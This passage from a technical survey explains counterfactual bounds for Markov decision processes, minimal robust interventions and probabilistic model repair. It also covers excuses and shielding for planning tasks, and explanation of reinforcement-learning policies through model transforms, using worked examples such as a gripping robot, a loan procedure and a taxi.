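The previous section used stability to derive the exact value of 0.43 for the dropped part, but stability does not narrow the range here because Lally and colleagues impose it only for the observed result, the drop. Oberst and Sontag require it for every result that might have been observed. Under their definition, if grip A had held the part, grip B would have had to hold it too, so x must be 0.3. Anyone who accepts this full condition can therefore use narrower bounds than those of Lally and colleagues.

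They justify monotonicity with an example in which the Gumbel-max model gives an odd answer. A step can lead to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it leads to state 1. Had the step started from a different state, it could have led only to state 0, with probability 0.4, or to state 2, with probability 0.6. Observing state 1 seems to give no reason to favour state 0 or state 2, yet the Gumbel-max model changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Stability alone allows each probability to take any value from 0 to 1. Under monotonicity neither probability can rise, and because they sum to 1, neither can fall, so they stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

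Both assumptions can be false. Suppose two drugs each save half of all patients. Stability implies that a patient who died on one would also have died on the other. But if each drug works for a different genetic type, every patient who died would have lived on the other drug. Someone who assumed stability would then clear a doctor whose choice of drug decided whether the patient lived. Monotonicity fails for the robot if grip A is a suction cup that needs smooth surfaces and grip B has jaws that need rough ones. A part that slips off the suction cup is then probably rough, so grip B would be more likely than usual to hold it. Neither situation is detectable from records of single attempts, although a doctor or engineer may know of it. Lally and colleagues therefore also give the formulas without the assumptions.

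How much depends on the assumptions can be seen in five test models. In two of them a robot crosses a small grid and moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 or 0.4. Another is the sepsis simulator from the previous section. In Frozen Lake, a robot fetches a frisbee without falling into a hole, and in Aircraft a plane avoids another plane. Applying the bounds at each step of an observed run gives an interval counterfactual MDP. An algorithm then finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case the intervals allow. The table gives the average width of the intervals and this guaranteed reward:

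| Model | Width with both assumptions | Width with neither | Reward with both | Reward with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.9 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 345 | 332 |
| Grid, 0.4 | 0.552 | 0.646 | −84.5 | −102 |
| Sepsis | 0.138 | 0.140 | 1,640 | 1,630 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.307 | 0.359 | 37.1 | 32.8 |
| Aircraft | 0.180 | 0.190 | −104 | −187 |

The width of the bounds depends far more on how predictable the model is than on the assumptions. (The averages leave out transitions with an upper bound of 0, so they may understate the effect of stability.) Lally and colleagues take this as evidence that the assumptions are not too restrictive. It also weakens the case for making them, because dropping them widens the bounds only slightly, except in Aircraft, and the guarantee then no longer depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

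### The same causal model at every step

These bounds treat each step separately, so the worst case can use different causal models at different steps. Haugh and Singal show how much this matters with the example of a casino that secretly switches between a fair die and a loaded one. A court wants to know how much of the casino's winnings came from cheating, given the rolls that players saw. It can again find only upper and lower bounds on what the casino would have won with a fair die, which linear programs can compute. Requiring the same causal model for every roll tightens these bounds.

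The robot shows the size of the effect. In the previous section it used grip A on three parts, picked up the first and dropped the other two. Suppose it had used grip B throughout. The first part would have held with probability x / 0.3 and each of the others with probability (0.6 − x) / 0.7. With the same x for all three parts, the expected number of successes is

x / 0.3 + 2 · (0.6 − x) / 0.7,

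which lies between 1.71 and 1.86. If x may differ from part to part, the range is 0.86 to 2.71. A high x is good for the first part and bad for the other two, so much of the uncertainty cancels out when x has to stay the same.

Over a very long run, the effect of x cancels completely. Grip A holds three parts in ten, so the average for grip B is x + (0.6 − x) = 0.6. Haugh and Singal prove a corresponding result for the casino's average winnings per roll. The choice of causal model therefore matters most for explaining a single run.

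Requiring the same model at every step is reasonable if the same physical process operates throughout. But then the steps are no longer separate problems, so the simple formulas and the step-by-step search for a policy would not apply directly.

### Probabilities estimated from data

All of this assumes that the MDP's probabilities are exactly right. In their later paper on statistical and causal uncertainties, Lally and colleagues estimate the probabilities from recorded runs. They count how often each action in each state led to each next state, then compute a confidence interval for each probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for proportions. The result is an interval MDP, which contains every MDP whose probabilities lie within the intervals. They assume that the possible transitions are known, so only the probabilities have to be estimated.

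The method divides the permitted error of 0.1 equally among the uncertain transitions so that all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 0.9. If the intervals are all correct, so are the counterfactual bounds derived from them, so the bounds also hold with at least 90% confidence. This guarantee depends on stability and monotonicity, which more data cannot confirm. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and their results.

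The counterfactual bounds are the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound over all MDPs whose probabilities lie within the intervals. Suppose that a few hundred trials of each grip have narrowed the success probabilities to 0.25–0.35 for grip A and 0.55–0.65 for grip B. For the dropped part, the lower bound is lowest when A's probability is 0.35 and B's is 0.55, which gives (0.55 − 0.35) / 0.65, or about 0.31. The highest upper bound is 0.65, so the range widens from 0.43–0.60 to 0.31–0.65.

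When there are many possible next states, the extreme values may be incompatible, because the probabilities of a real MDP must add up to 1. This affects which bounds are tight:

- The upper bounds are always tight.
- The lower bounds are tight if the alternative is the observed state-action pair itself, if the two pairs have no possible next state in common, or if stability allows a probability of 0.
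- The other lower bounds are conservative. They subtract the upper bounds of all other results from 1, although no single MDP may reach all those upper bounds together. The true minimum can be higher but not lower.

A further optimisation replaces the conservative bounds with exact ones. It changed the bounds for at most 4.4% of transitions in the test models, and increased the time per run for sepsis from about two and a half minutes to about 24. Lally and colleagues recommend the quicker formulas.

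The worst case over a whole run is also conservative because, when the probabilities are estimated, it may combine values from different MDPs and so might not be possible in any of them. If the probabilities are known, every combination of values within the counterfactual intervals corresponds to some causal model, as long as that model may vary from step to step.

### The smallest change that is certain to be enough

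Lally and colleagues define a minimal robust counterfactual intervention for an observed run whose total reward fell short of a threshold λ. It is a policy for the alternative run, together with a number k*, such that

- the policy changes at most k* of the observed actions, however the alternative run unfolds;
- its expected total reward is at least λ in the worst case that the counterfactual intervals allow;
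- no policy with fewer changes achieves this.

To find it, they combine the counter from the k-change program with a search for the worst case. Let Vₜ(s, k) be the best guaranteed reward from step t onwards, in state s with k changes left. It is the highest value, over all permitted actions a, of

R(s, a) + min Σ P(s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′, k′),

where the sum covers all next states s′, the minimum covers all distributions P within the intervals for that step, and k′ is the number of changes left after a. To find the minimum, one gives every next state its lowest possible probability and then assigns the rest to the worst states first, up to their upper bounds. The number k* is then the smallest k for which the value at the start of the run reaches λ.

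In the example with three parts, suppose λ is 1.4 successes. With exact probabilities, switching to grip B for one of the dropped parts gives an expected total of 1.43, so one change is enough. With the estimated intervals, the same change guarantees an expected total of only 1.31, so a second change is needed, which raises the guarantee to 1.62. The second change may be unnecessary under the true probabilities, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

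The same method with the inequalities reversed finds the fewest changes that would have turned a success into a failure. These changes show which actions the success depended on. Lally and colleagues regard their interventions as a robust counterpart of actual causes, except that the outcome must change in expectation rather than on one known path.

### What the experiments show

One test compares the bounds with a value that is known. Averaged over many observed runs, the counterfactual reward of a policy must equal its ordinary expected reward, which one can calculate directly from the MDP. For the more predictable grid this is 333. The table gives the average bounds over 100 observed runs:

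| Source of the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact MDP | 249 | 387 |

All the ranges contain 333, as they should. More data narrows them, but only to 249–387, because the remaining width comes from the unknown causal model. With 100,000 runs, the unknown model already accounts for 138 of the 164 points between the bounds. In the less predictable grid, the exact bounds are −192 and 102 around a true value of −40.1, so a single observed run there reveals little about the reward an alternative policy would have earned.

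Another test takes policies computed from 100,000 simulated runs and measures their worst-case reward over all causal models that fit the true MDP:

| Model | Highest possible | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.9 | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| Grid, 0.4 | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Estimating the probabilities barely reduced the robust policies' performance except in Aircraft. On Frozen Lake, where reaching the frisbee gives a reward of 100 and falling into a hole gives −100, the Gumbel-max policies had a worst case slightly below zero.

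The comparison favours the robust policies by design, since they maximise the quantity in the table. It also covers only causal models that satisfy monotonicity, which the Gumbel-max model can violate. The robust policies' advantage does not seem to depend on this restriction, though. In the earlier experiments with known probabilities, they guaranteed 32.8 on Frozen Lake without either assumption. The Gumbel-max policies had a worst case of 2.6 there even with both assumptions, and allowing more models could not have raised it.

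For explanations, the number of changes matters more than the reward. Gumbel-max policies often appeared to reach the threshold with fewer changes than the exact worst case requires, particularly in Aircraft and the more predictable grid. Someone relying on such an explanation might conclude that one different decision would have prevented the failure, even though it would not have done so under other equally possible causal models.

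The explanation for the robot that ran into the fire is more robust to uncertainty about the causal model. The robot needed one change to avoid the fire and two to reach the goal in over 60% of runs. Lally and colleagues drew those runs from the causal model least favourable to the policy, so 60% is a conservative figure.

### The price of caution

The guarantee becomes weaker as models grow. Dividing the permitted error of 0.1 among 10,000 uncertain transitions instead of ten makes each interval about 1.7 times as wide, even with the same number of observations per transition. Larger models also usually have fewer observations per transition. In the experiments, the guaranteed rewards for sepsis and Aircraft were somewhat lower than with exact probabilities, and Lally and colleagues acknowledge that the method may then change more actions than necessary.

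Computing time is less of a problem. For Aircraft, building the interval counterfactual MDP from data took 10 seconds per run with the conservative formulas, compared with 293 seconds for the Gumbel-max version, which has to sample noise. For sepsis, the Gumbel-max version was too slow to use.

The robust policy's caution can also leave a failure unexplained. In the less predictable grid, the policy sometimes repeated the observed actions because no change was certain to improve the result. For one simulated sepsis patient who died, the Gumbel-max policy had a higher average reward than the robust policy across sampled causal models, although neither reliably improved on what had happened. A doctor reviewing this case may well want to see a treatment that would probably, though not certainly, have helped.

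Computing the number of changes in the best case as well can serve both purposes, and it takes only a second run of the same program. If the best-case and worst-case numbers are the same, the uncertainty does not affect the size of the explanation. For the three parts and a threshold of 1.4, the number is one in the best case and two in the worst, so a single change might have been enough, but only further trials of the grips could confirm this.

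## The smallest change to the model's probabilities

Some of the model's probabilities depend on design decisions, although the methods so far treated them as facts about the world, sometimes uncertain ones. For example, a bank decides how strictly it reviews applications, and an engineer can give a robot a better gripper. If a system fails too often, one can keep the policy fixed and look for the smallest change to the probabilities that would make the system meet the requirement. *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2011) introduced this problem as model repair.

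They define it for Markov chains, where any policy is already fixed. The user chooses which probabilities may change and supplies a cost function, typically a weighted sum of the squared changes. A solution is a new chain that

- meets the specification;
- has the lowest cost of all chains that do;
- has exactly the same possible transitions as the old one, so that only their probabilities differ.

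### Probabilities as unknowns

The first step is to replace the changeable probabilities with variables, which gives a parametric Markov chain. In the loan example, let e be the probability of an error in the form, r the probability that the bank asks for rework, and q the probability that it rejects a resubmission. The impatient client always fails after an error and quits at Rework with probability 0.7, so the probability of rejection is

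f(e, r, q) = e + (1 − e) · r · (0.7 + 0.3q).

Loops turn this function into a fraction. Bartocci and colleagues use the example of simulating a die with coin tosses. The result is 1 if the first two coins show heads and the third shows tails. If the third shows heads, the process returns to the second toss. With probabilities of heads p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability of a 1 is

p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) / (1 − p₂ · p₃),

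which is 1/6 for fair coins. In general, the reachability probability is a rational function of the parameters, meaning one polynomial divided by another. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015), in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, describe how programs compute it by removing states one at a time. When a program removes state s, it adds P(a, s) · P(s, b) / (1 − P(s, s)) to the probability of going directly from a to b, which accounts for all the routes through s.

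Model repair then becomes a nonlinear program: minimise the cost, subject to f ≤ λ and to every changed probability staying strictly between 0 and 1. For the die, suppose that a 1 may come up with probability at most 1/8. The weights in the cost function affect which coins change most:

| Probability of heads | Original | Repair with equal weights | Repair with weights 10, 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
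| Coin 1 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.488 |
| Coin 2 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.466 |
| Coin 3 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.606 |

A solver for such programs searches from a starting point, usually the unchanged model, and may miss a repair elsewhere. Bartocci and colleagues therefore add a test that can prove no repair exists.

### Repairing the loan procedure

For a limit of 0.2, changing only the probability of rework requires

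r ≤ (0.2 − 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.76) ≈ 0.208.

The bank would have to ask for rework on about one application in five instead of every second one. Neither of the other two probabilities is enough by itself. Without any errors in the form, the client still fails with probability 0.38, and if the bank accepts every resubmission, with probability 0.383. Both changes together only lower it to 0.35. (Strictly, the definition excludes these changes because they delete transitions, but very small probabilities would give almost the same results.)

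If all three may change, the cheapest repair combines them, because squaring makes one large change more expensive than several small ones:

| Probability | Original | Rework only | Equal weights | Weight of 10 on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the form | 0.05 | 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.021 |
| Request for rework | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.266 | 0.243 |
| Resubmission rejected | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
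| Client rejected in the end | 0.411 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The counterfactual strategy for this client was to quit at Rework with probability 0.145 instead of 0.7, but the bank cannot make clients do that. Its designers can use the function f to work out the effect of changes the bank can make. Asking for rework one percentage point less often lowers the probability of rejection by 0.72 points, while rejecting resubmissions one point less often lowers it by only 0.14 points, since few of these clients resubmit. Even if the bank never asked for rework, 5% of these clients would still fail because of errors, so a limit below 0.05 would require a better form or better help for clients who make a mistake.

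### How large a chain can be

Bartocci and colleagues also repaired a model of an attack on the servers that translate internet names into numerical addresses. The attacker sends forged answers and hopes that one of them carries the right identification number. If the server also sends its queries from randomly chosen ports, the attacker has to guess the port too. The repair finds how many ports the server needs to keep the probability of a successful attack at or below 0.05:

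| Requests by the server | States | Ports needed | Time to compute the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.4 seconds |
| 5 | 1,237 | 24 | 16 seconds |
| 8 | 6,625 | 38 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 14,992 | 47 | 8.8 hours |

Almost all the time goes into computing the rational function. The optimisation itself did not slow down as the model grew.

Pathak and colleagues use a greedy method that avoids computing the function. It uses an ordinary model checker to find the probability of failure from every state, then picks a state on a likely route to failure and moves some probability from its more dangerous successors to its safer ones. It repeats this until the chain meets the limit. In the loan example, it might lower the probability of moving from Application to Rework, where the client fails with probability 0.76, and raise the probability of moving to the granted loan by the same amount.

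No such step raises the probability of failure from any state. Pathak and colleagues also prove that when no step is possible, the probability of failure is as low as it can be. They state this for all parametric chains, but it does not hold if one parameter has opposite effects in different states. Suppose a shorter form causes fewer errors but slightly more requests for rework. Shortening the form makes Application worse and lengthening it makes Start worse, so the method changes nothing, even if a shorter form would help overall. The method also doesn't guarantee the smallest change, because it chooses a state without considering the size of the change.

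It is much faster, though. The largest test used a 6.5-million-state model of a protocol for anonymous communication and took about 11 minutes. In another test, a robot had to cross a grid with a probability of at most 0.001 of entering a fatal state. With 65,537 states, the repair took just over three minutes and changed 888 transitions. With about a million states, the reported run ended at a probability of 0.036, well above the limit.

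The probabilities that changed in the robot test belonged to a learned controller, so this model repair was a change of policy. Once a policy and an MDP are combined into a single Markov chain, the chain no longer shows which probabilities came from the policy and which from the MDP. A user who wants to repair only the environment has to mark its transitions beforehand.

### Repairs that must work for every policy

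If the policy is open, the requirement usually has to hold under all policies. No change to the bank's probabilities can achieve this for the loan procedure, because a client who consults an adviser and then quits always fails.

Suppose instead that clients could not quit and that the limit was 0.05. A client who applies straight away then fails with probability 0.001 + 0.19r, and one who consults first fails with probability 0.02. The worst case is the larger of the two. Lowering r to 0.258 meets the limit. Below r = 0.1, consulting first is the worse policy, so lowering r further doesn't change the worst case. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the function for an MDP generally consists of such pieces, one for each region of the parameter space where a different policy is optimal. Computing all the pieces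 exactly usually takes too much computation.

In *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Hahn and colleagues (2013) therefore look for approximate repairs. Their region method divides the parameter space into boxes. For each box, they try to prove that the requirement holds everywhere in it or fails everywhere in it, and they split the box if they can prove neither. The boxes where the requirement holds give an upper bound on the size of the smallest repair, and the undecided boxes give a lower bound.

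Their alternative is to sample the parameter space with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate repairs through it. Each candidate moves partly towards the best point it has visited and partly towards the best point any candidate has visited. Points where the model violates the requirement receive a large penalty.

They tested the region method and the swarm on a virus that spreads through a network of nine computers and may attack them in any order. Even with its best strategy, the virus should need at least 20 attacks on average to reach the opposite corner, but it originally needed 16. The region method took two minutes on this 809-state model and found that raising two detection probabilities from 0.5 to about 0.60 was enough, a change of size 0.02044. The swarm took four to six seconds and found repairs of size 0.02000 to 0.02040. It gives no lower bound, so the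 swarm alone doesn't show how close these repairs are to the minimum.

Recent region methods have the same difficulty with boundaries. The algorithm in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) refines boxes until it has classified a chosen share of the parameter space. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026), which treats models with random delays, reports that large areas are quick to decide but that progress slows exponentially near the boundary between satisfaction and violation. At the time limit, 2.2% of the space was still undecided in one manufacturing model and 10.9% in a polling model. This is a problem for model repair because the smallest change usually lies on this boundary.

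Chi and colleagues replace the exact function with a polynomial. They sample parameter values, compute the result of the optimal policy for each, and fit the polynomial with a linear program. At a chosen confidence level, the error stays within a known margin for all but a small share of the parameter values. They then search for the parameters with the best result, and have tested several search methods on 2,997 benchmarks. The error margin might not hold for a repair found this way, so one should check the repaired model with an ordinary model checker.

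Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs*, consider the easier requirement of finding new probabilities together with one policy that meets the limit. In the loan example, the bank might ask for rework on 35% of applications while the client quits there with probability 0.31 instead of 0.7. Together these changes bring the probability of rejection to 0.2, although neither would be enough alone.

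The resulting program contains products of action probabilities, transition probabilities and failure probabilities. Cubuktepe and colleagues replace it with a series of convex programs, each of which is a good approximation near the previous solution. They also replace the equations with inequalities, so the computed probability of failure may be too high but never too low, and every solution therefore meets the limit. The method handled models with up to about 100,000 states and many parameters, but it may stop at a repair that is the smallest only among similar repairs.

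### Adding and deleting transitions

Sometimes the sensible repair is to make a mistake impossible, for example with an online form that rejects invalid entries. The original definition excludes this because it requires every transition to remain possible. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) also allows repairs that add or delete transitions.

The problem is harder if transitions may disappear. Even deciding whether some choice of parameters makes a parametric chain certain to reach a target, or certain not to, is then NP-complete, whereas it takes polynomial time if every transition must remain. Synthesising probabilistic programs is undecidable in general, so Češka and colleagues restrict the search to a finite list of options for each changeable part of the model. Finding a combination that meets the requirement is then decidable, though still NP-complete. Each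 option can have a weight, and the search can look for the combination with the lowest total weight.

The number of combinations grows exponentially, so the search has to rule out many at once. One of the paper's methods does this with critical subsystems. Suppose the bank first tries accepting all resubmissions, which still leaves a 0.383 probability of rejection. The states Start, Application and Rework alone account for 0.3325 of it. Any other combination that leaves these three states unchanged must therefore fail too, however it changes the handling of errors, consultations and resubmissions, so the program can skip it.

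The second method treats the choice among repairs as an action in an MDP and lets a policy mix options from different repairs. If even the lowest probability of failure in this MDP is above the limit, no repair in the group can work. If the result is inconclusive, the method splits the group and repeats the test on each part.

Češka and colleagues applied these ideas to a program that switches a device between power states. The program had over 300,000 possible versions, whose models averaged more than 5,000 states. The search proved within 20 minutes that no version could meet three requirements together, although each was achievable alone. Checking the versions one by one took more than 20 hours. The method based on critical subsystems slows down considerably when the limit is close to the true probability.

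Another way to handle large models is to group similar states and repair the smaller, abstract model. *Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) does this for systems without probabilities, and measures the size of a repair by how much it changes the model's structure. If the abstract model is too coarse to show whether the requirement holds, the method splits a group of states and checks again. Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros later extended the approach to Markov chains.

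### A reason for each change

A repair with several changes is easier to understand if each change comes with a reason. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Explainable Reactive Synthesis*, give such reasons for repairs to reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs. Their systems have no probabilities. A repair can change a state's output or redirect a transition, and a minimal repair makes the fewest such changes.

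Their example is an arbiter that gives two clients access to a shared resource. The first version simply alternates between them, so it sometimes grants access that nobody requested. The explanation of the repair goes step by step:

1. A run in which a client gets access without asking justifies two changes. The arbiter now starts without granting access, and it waits until a request arrives.
2. As a result, client 0 never gets access. A run showing this justifies a new state that serves client 0.
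3. If both clients ask at once, only client 1 gets access. This justifies another redirected transition.
4. Client 0 can still miss out if the clients take turns asking, which justifies the last two redirections.

Each group of changes eliminates the run that justifies it, and no smaller part of the group would eliminate that run. The reader can also see that some changes are needed only because of earlier ones.

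Checking whether a repair with k operations exists takes time polynomial in the size of the system but exponential in k, so small repairs take relatively little computation to find. When the limit is on a probability, a single run would often not be enough to justify a change, but a critical subsystem could be used instead. In the loan example, the subsystem of Start, Application and Rework would justify asking for rework less often.

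### When a repair explains the failure

A repair explains a failure only if the changed probabilities represent something that someone can change, or if the original values may have been wrong. In the model of the server attack, the number of ports meets the first condition because the server's operator can set it directly. It is less clear whether the die's coins do, because a coin that shows heads with probability 0.444, as the repair requires, may be hard to make.

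For the bank, the answer depends on why it asks for rework. If reviewers return applications over trivial details, they can stop, and 0.208 is a useful target. If half the applications lack a necessary document, the bank can reach the target either by getting clients to send that document earlier or by letting incomplete applications proceed. These repairs are equally good in the model, because it does not include whether clients repay their loans.

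The cost function has the same weakness. Squared changes don't measure money or effort, and reducing errors from 5% to almost zero may be far harder than the equal weights in the repair imply. The weights should therefore come from someone who knows how much money or effort each change would take.

Comparing the repair with the data can show whether the original value might be wrong. Suppose the bank estimated the 0.5 from ten applications, five of which needed rework. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.19 to 0.81, which includes 0.208. The procedure might therefore already meet the limit, and the bank should collect more data before changing anything. If 20 of 40 applications needed rework, the interval is 0.34 to 0.66, so an error in this estimate alone is unlikely to explain the violation.

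Pathak and colleagues tested whether a repair can recover the correct value of a parameter that was set wrong. In the protocol for anonymous communication, they lowered the probability of forwarding a message from 0.8 to 0.1, then repaired the model towards its original result. In five of six cases the repaired value was between 0.80 and 0.82, and in the other it was 0.64. But they allowed only the transitions with the wrong parameter to change. If other probabilities could have changed too, the smallest repair might have spread the correction over several of them, including some that were already correct.

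## The smallest change to the planning task

A target such as asking for rework on 20.8% of applications tells the bank how far to go, but not what to do differently. A rule such as "the bank reviews a returned application only after the client resubmits it" is easier to act on, because a person can read it and decide whether to drop it. Planning software works with descriptions made of such rules. A planning task consists of

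- facts that can be true or false, such as "door 1 is locked";
- actions, each with preconditions (what must hold before the action) and effects (which facts it makes true or false);
- an initial state, which lists the facts that hold at the start;
- a goal.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. In classical planning, every action has exactly one result, so a sequence either reaches the goal or does not. The typical failure is that no plan exists.

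### Excuses for an unsolvable task

Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, wanted a household robot to tell its user why it could not carry out a command. The robot's cameras sometimes missed an object on a table, and the planner then failed to find a plan and gave no reason. They define an excuse as a change to the initial state that makes the task solvable. It may change facts and add objects, but it may not delete objects or change facts that contribute directly to the goal, since the easiest excuse would otherwise be to assume the goal had already been achieved. They also keep the goal fixed, because dropping it explains nothing. Changing the actions might sometimes give a better explanation, for example if the robot has no action for unlocking doors, but there are far more ways to change the actions than the initial state.

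In the paper's example, a robot in room 0 must reach room 1. Door 1 leads there, and door 2 leads to room 2. Both doors are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1.

| Excuse | What the robot could then do |
|---|---|
| Door 1 is unlocked | Go straight to room 1 |
| Key 1 is in room 0 | Unlock door 1 |
| Door 2 is unlocked | Fetch key 1 from room 2, then unlock door 1 |
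| The robot holds key 2 | Unlock door 2, fetch key 1, then unlock door 1 |

Each excuse changes a single fact, so the number of changes cannot be used to rank them. Göbelbecker and colleagues use three grades instead. An excuse is acceptable if no part of it would be enough alone. It is good if no more basic excuse accounts for it. They find "door 1 is unlocked" unsatisfying because the robot could unlock that door itself if key 1 were in room 0 or door 2 were open. The last two excuses account for each other, because the robot could open door 2 if it had key 2, and could eventually get key 2 if door 2 were open. Neither is more basic, so both are good. A perfect excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, where the user assigns a cost to changing each kind of fact.

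To find excuses, the method builds a second planning task with extra actions that change facts or add objects. A plan can use these actions only before its first ordinary action, and their costs are set so high that an additional change is never worth the steps it would save later. A standard cost-minimising planner then finds the changes with the lowest total cost. If excuses may add any number of objects, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an excuse exists. With a reasonable limit on new objects, the problem is as hard as planning itself.

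Finding the lowest-cost excuse can take a long time. In one delivery task from which the researchers had deleted many facts, a fast search without that guarantee found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about a second. A search that guarantees the lowest cost took 29 minutes and found one with a cost of 4.5.

Welt, Lodemann and colleagues, in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*, change the whole task instead of its initial state. They look for the fewest state variables whose removal makes the task solvable, and again never remove variables that appear in the goal. In the robot's case, removing the lock on door 1 would be enough. If removing a set H of variables leaves the task unsolvable, every correction must include at least one variable outside H. The method next tries a smallest set that satisfies all such conditions found so far. It solved 329 test tasks,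 while trying all sets in order of size solved 50 of them in the same time limit. The correction shows where the obstacle is, but it is coarser than an excuse because it removes the lock everywhere in the description and does not specify what state the door should have been in.

### Making a failure unreachable

Excuses are changes that make a goal reachable. To prevent a failure, one can treat the failure as the goal and look for the fewest changes that leave no plan for reaching it. Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) call this shielding in *Planning Task Shielding*.

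Their example is an approval procedure much like the bank's. A client can submit an application, an employee can approve a complete application directly, and an employee can escalate a case if there are concerns about the client. No case should be both escalated and approved, but a planner finds a plan that submits an application, escalates it and then approves it. One change is enough to block this plan. The procedure can require a "safe client" before direct approval, or escalation can stop marking the case as escalated. The changes are equally small, but the second defeats the purpose of escalation. Pozanco and colleagues point out that choosing between them requires knowing what the actions mean.

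The method considers only three kinds of change: adding a precondition, removing an effect that makes a fact true, and adding an effect that makes a fact false. None of these can create a new way to reach the failure, though they may break something else, such as the route by which an ordinary client gets approval. One of the algorithms uses a planner to find a plan that reaches the failure, tries the changes that would block this plan, and repeats this for the next plan. If it tries all single changes before all pairs, and so on, the first solution it finds has the fewest changes.

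This search succeeded on 42 of 90 test tasks within half an hour each. A much simpler method, which picks the part of the failure that the fewest actions can bring about and removes that effect from all those actions, succeeded on all 90. It may suit someone who only wants a safe procedure, but probably not someone who wants to know what was wrong, because it made about 48% more changes than necessary on the synthetic tasks.

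### Transforms that explain a surprising policy

Readable changes can also explain the policy of an agent in an MDP. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) consider an agent, the actor, that has learned to maximise its reward. An observer expects the actor to follow a different policy, at least in some states. An explainer has a possibly incomplete model of the environment and looks for changes to that model under which the actor would behave as the observer expects.

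In one example, a taxi earns a reward for taking a passenger to a destination. The observer expects it to drive towards the passenger, but it sets off in another direction. The explainer first lets the taxi drive through walls and trains it again. The taxi still does not head for the passenger, so the reason is not that the observer overlooked the walls. Next, the explainer lets the taxi drive without fuel, and now it heads for the passenger. The explanation is that the taxi was driving to a fuel station, and the observer did not know it needed fuel.

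The taxi was right to refuel. The method explains behaviour that surprises an observer, whether or not that behaviour is a failure. The change to the task describes what the observer overlooked, and is not a repair, since nobody can build a taxi that needs no fuel.

Finkelstein and colleagues take their changes, which they call transforms, mostly from research on faster planning, where such simplifications have long been common:

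| Transform | What it does | What the observer may have overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| State reduction | Ignores a feature, such as the fuel level, and merges the states that differ only in it | That the feature matters |
| Most likely outcome | Gives an action's most likely result probability 1 | That the action can have other results |
| All outcomes | Turns each possible result into a separate action that the agent can choose | That the agent cannot choose its luck |
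| Precondition relaxation | Drops a condition for taking an action | The condition |
| Delete relaxation | Ignores effects that make a fact false | That the action uses something up or undoes something |

Merging states requires a rule for combining their probabilities. Each original state s gets a weight w(s), and the weights within a merged state g add up to 1. The new probability of going from g to g′ is then

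Σ w(s) · δ(s, a, s′), with the sum taken over all s in g and all s′ in g′.

Suppose the tank is either full or empty, each with weight ½. After merging, an attempt to drive succeeds with probability ½. If the fuel condition is dropped instead, driving always works. But refuelling does not help the taxi drive in either model, so the taxi has no reason to visit the station, and both transforms produce the behaviour the observer expected.

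The loan procedure shows how a transform can identify chance as the reason why the best policy differs from what an observer expects. A client who minimises the probability of rejection sees an adviser first and is rejected with probability 0.02. An observer might expect this client to apply straight away. The all-outcomes transform, applied to the bank's decision on ordinary applications, lets the client choose "granted". Applying straight away then fails only if the form contains an error and the later, assisted application also fails, which has probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The best policy in this model is therefore to apply straight away. The observer had apparently overlooked that the bank sends half of the ordinary applications back.

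Formally, the explainer solves the following problem for the original MDP M:

minimise d(M, M′) over all models M′ that a sequence of permitted transforms can produce, subject to the actor's policy in M′ agreeing with the observer's expectation in every state for which the observer has one.

In the experiments, the distance d is the number of transforms. In a supplement, Finkelstein and colleagues note that this count is meaningful only if each transform changes a single element of the model. Otherwise, removing all the walls at once would count the same as removing one.

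The basic search tries sequences of transforms in order of increasing distance, so under mild assumptions the first match is the closest. But the actor has to learn a new policy for every model. With 30 possible transforms there are 4,525 combinations of up to three, and in the experiments an actor trained for at least 600,000 episodes. One shortcut starts each round of training from a policy the actor has already learned, and first updates the states that the transform affects. The other tests transforms in groups. For example, if removing all walls makes no difference to the taxi, the search skips the individual walls, though it may then miss the closest model.

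The researchers tested this on 12 environments, most of them puzzles and navigation tasks, with at most three transforms per explanation. They measured the share of the observer's expected decisions that the actor matched in the changed model. The basic search produced the highest share, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the search with both shortcuts. With the faster search, the actor matched 84% of the expected decisions in the worst single-agent environment. In two environments with several agents, the faster search lost up to 10%.

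These figures are better evidence about the search than about the explanations. The observers were simulated, and each expected the best policy for a model that lacked something, such as the fuel condition or the walls. The list usually included a transform that reproduces this kind of mistake. A person might instead know that the taxi needs fuel but wrongly believe that the tank is full. Dropping the fuel condition would still make the taxi behave as this person expects, so the explanation would be about a misunderstanding the person doesn't have.

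### Counterfactual scenarios

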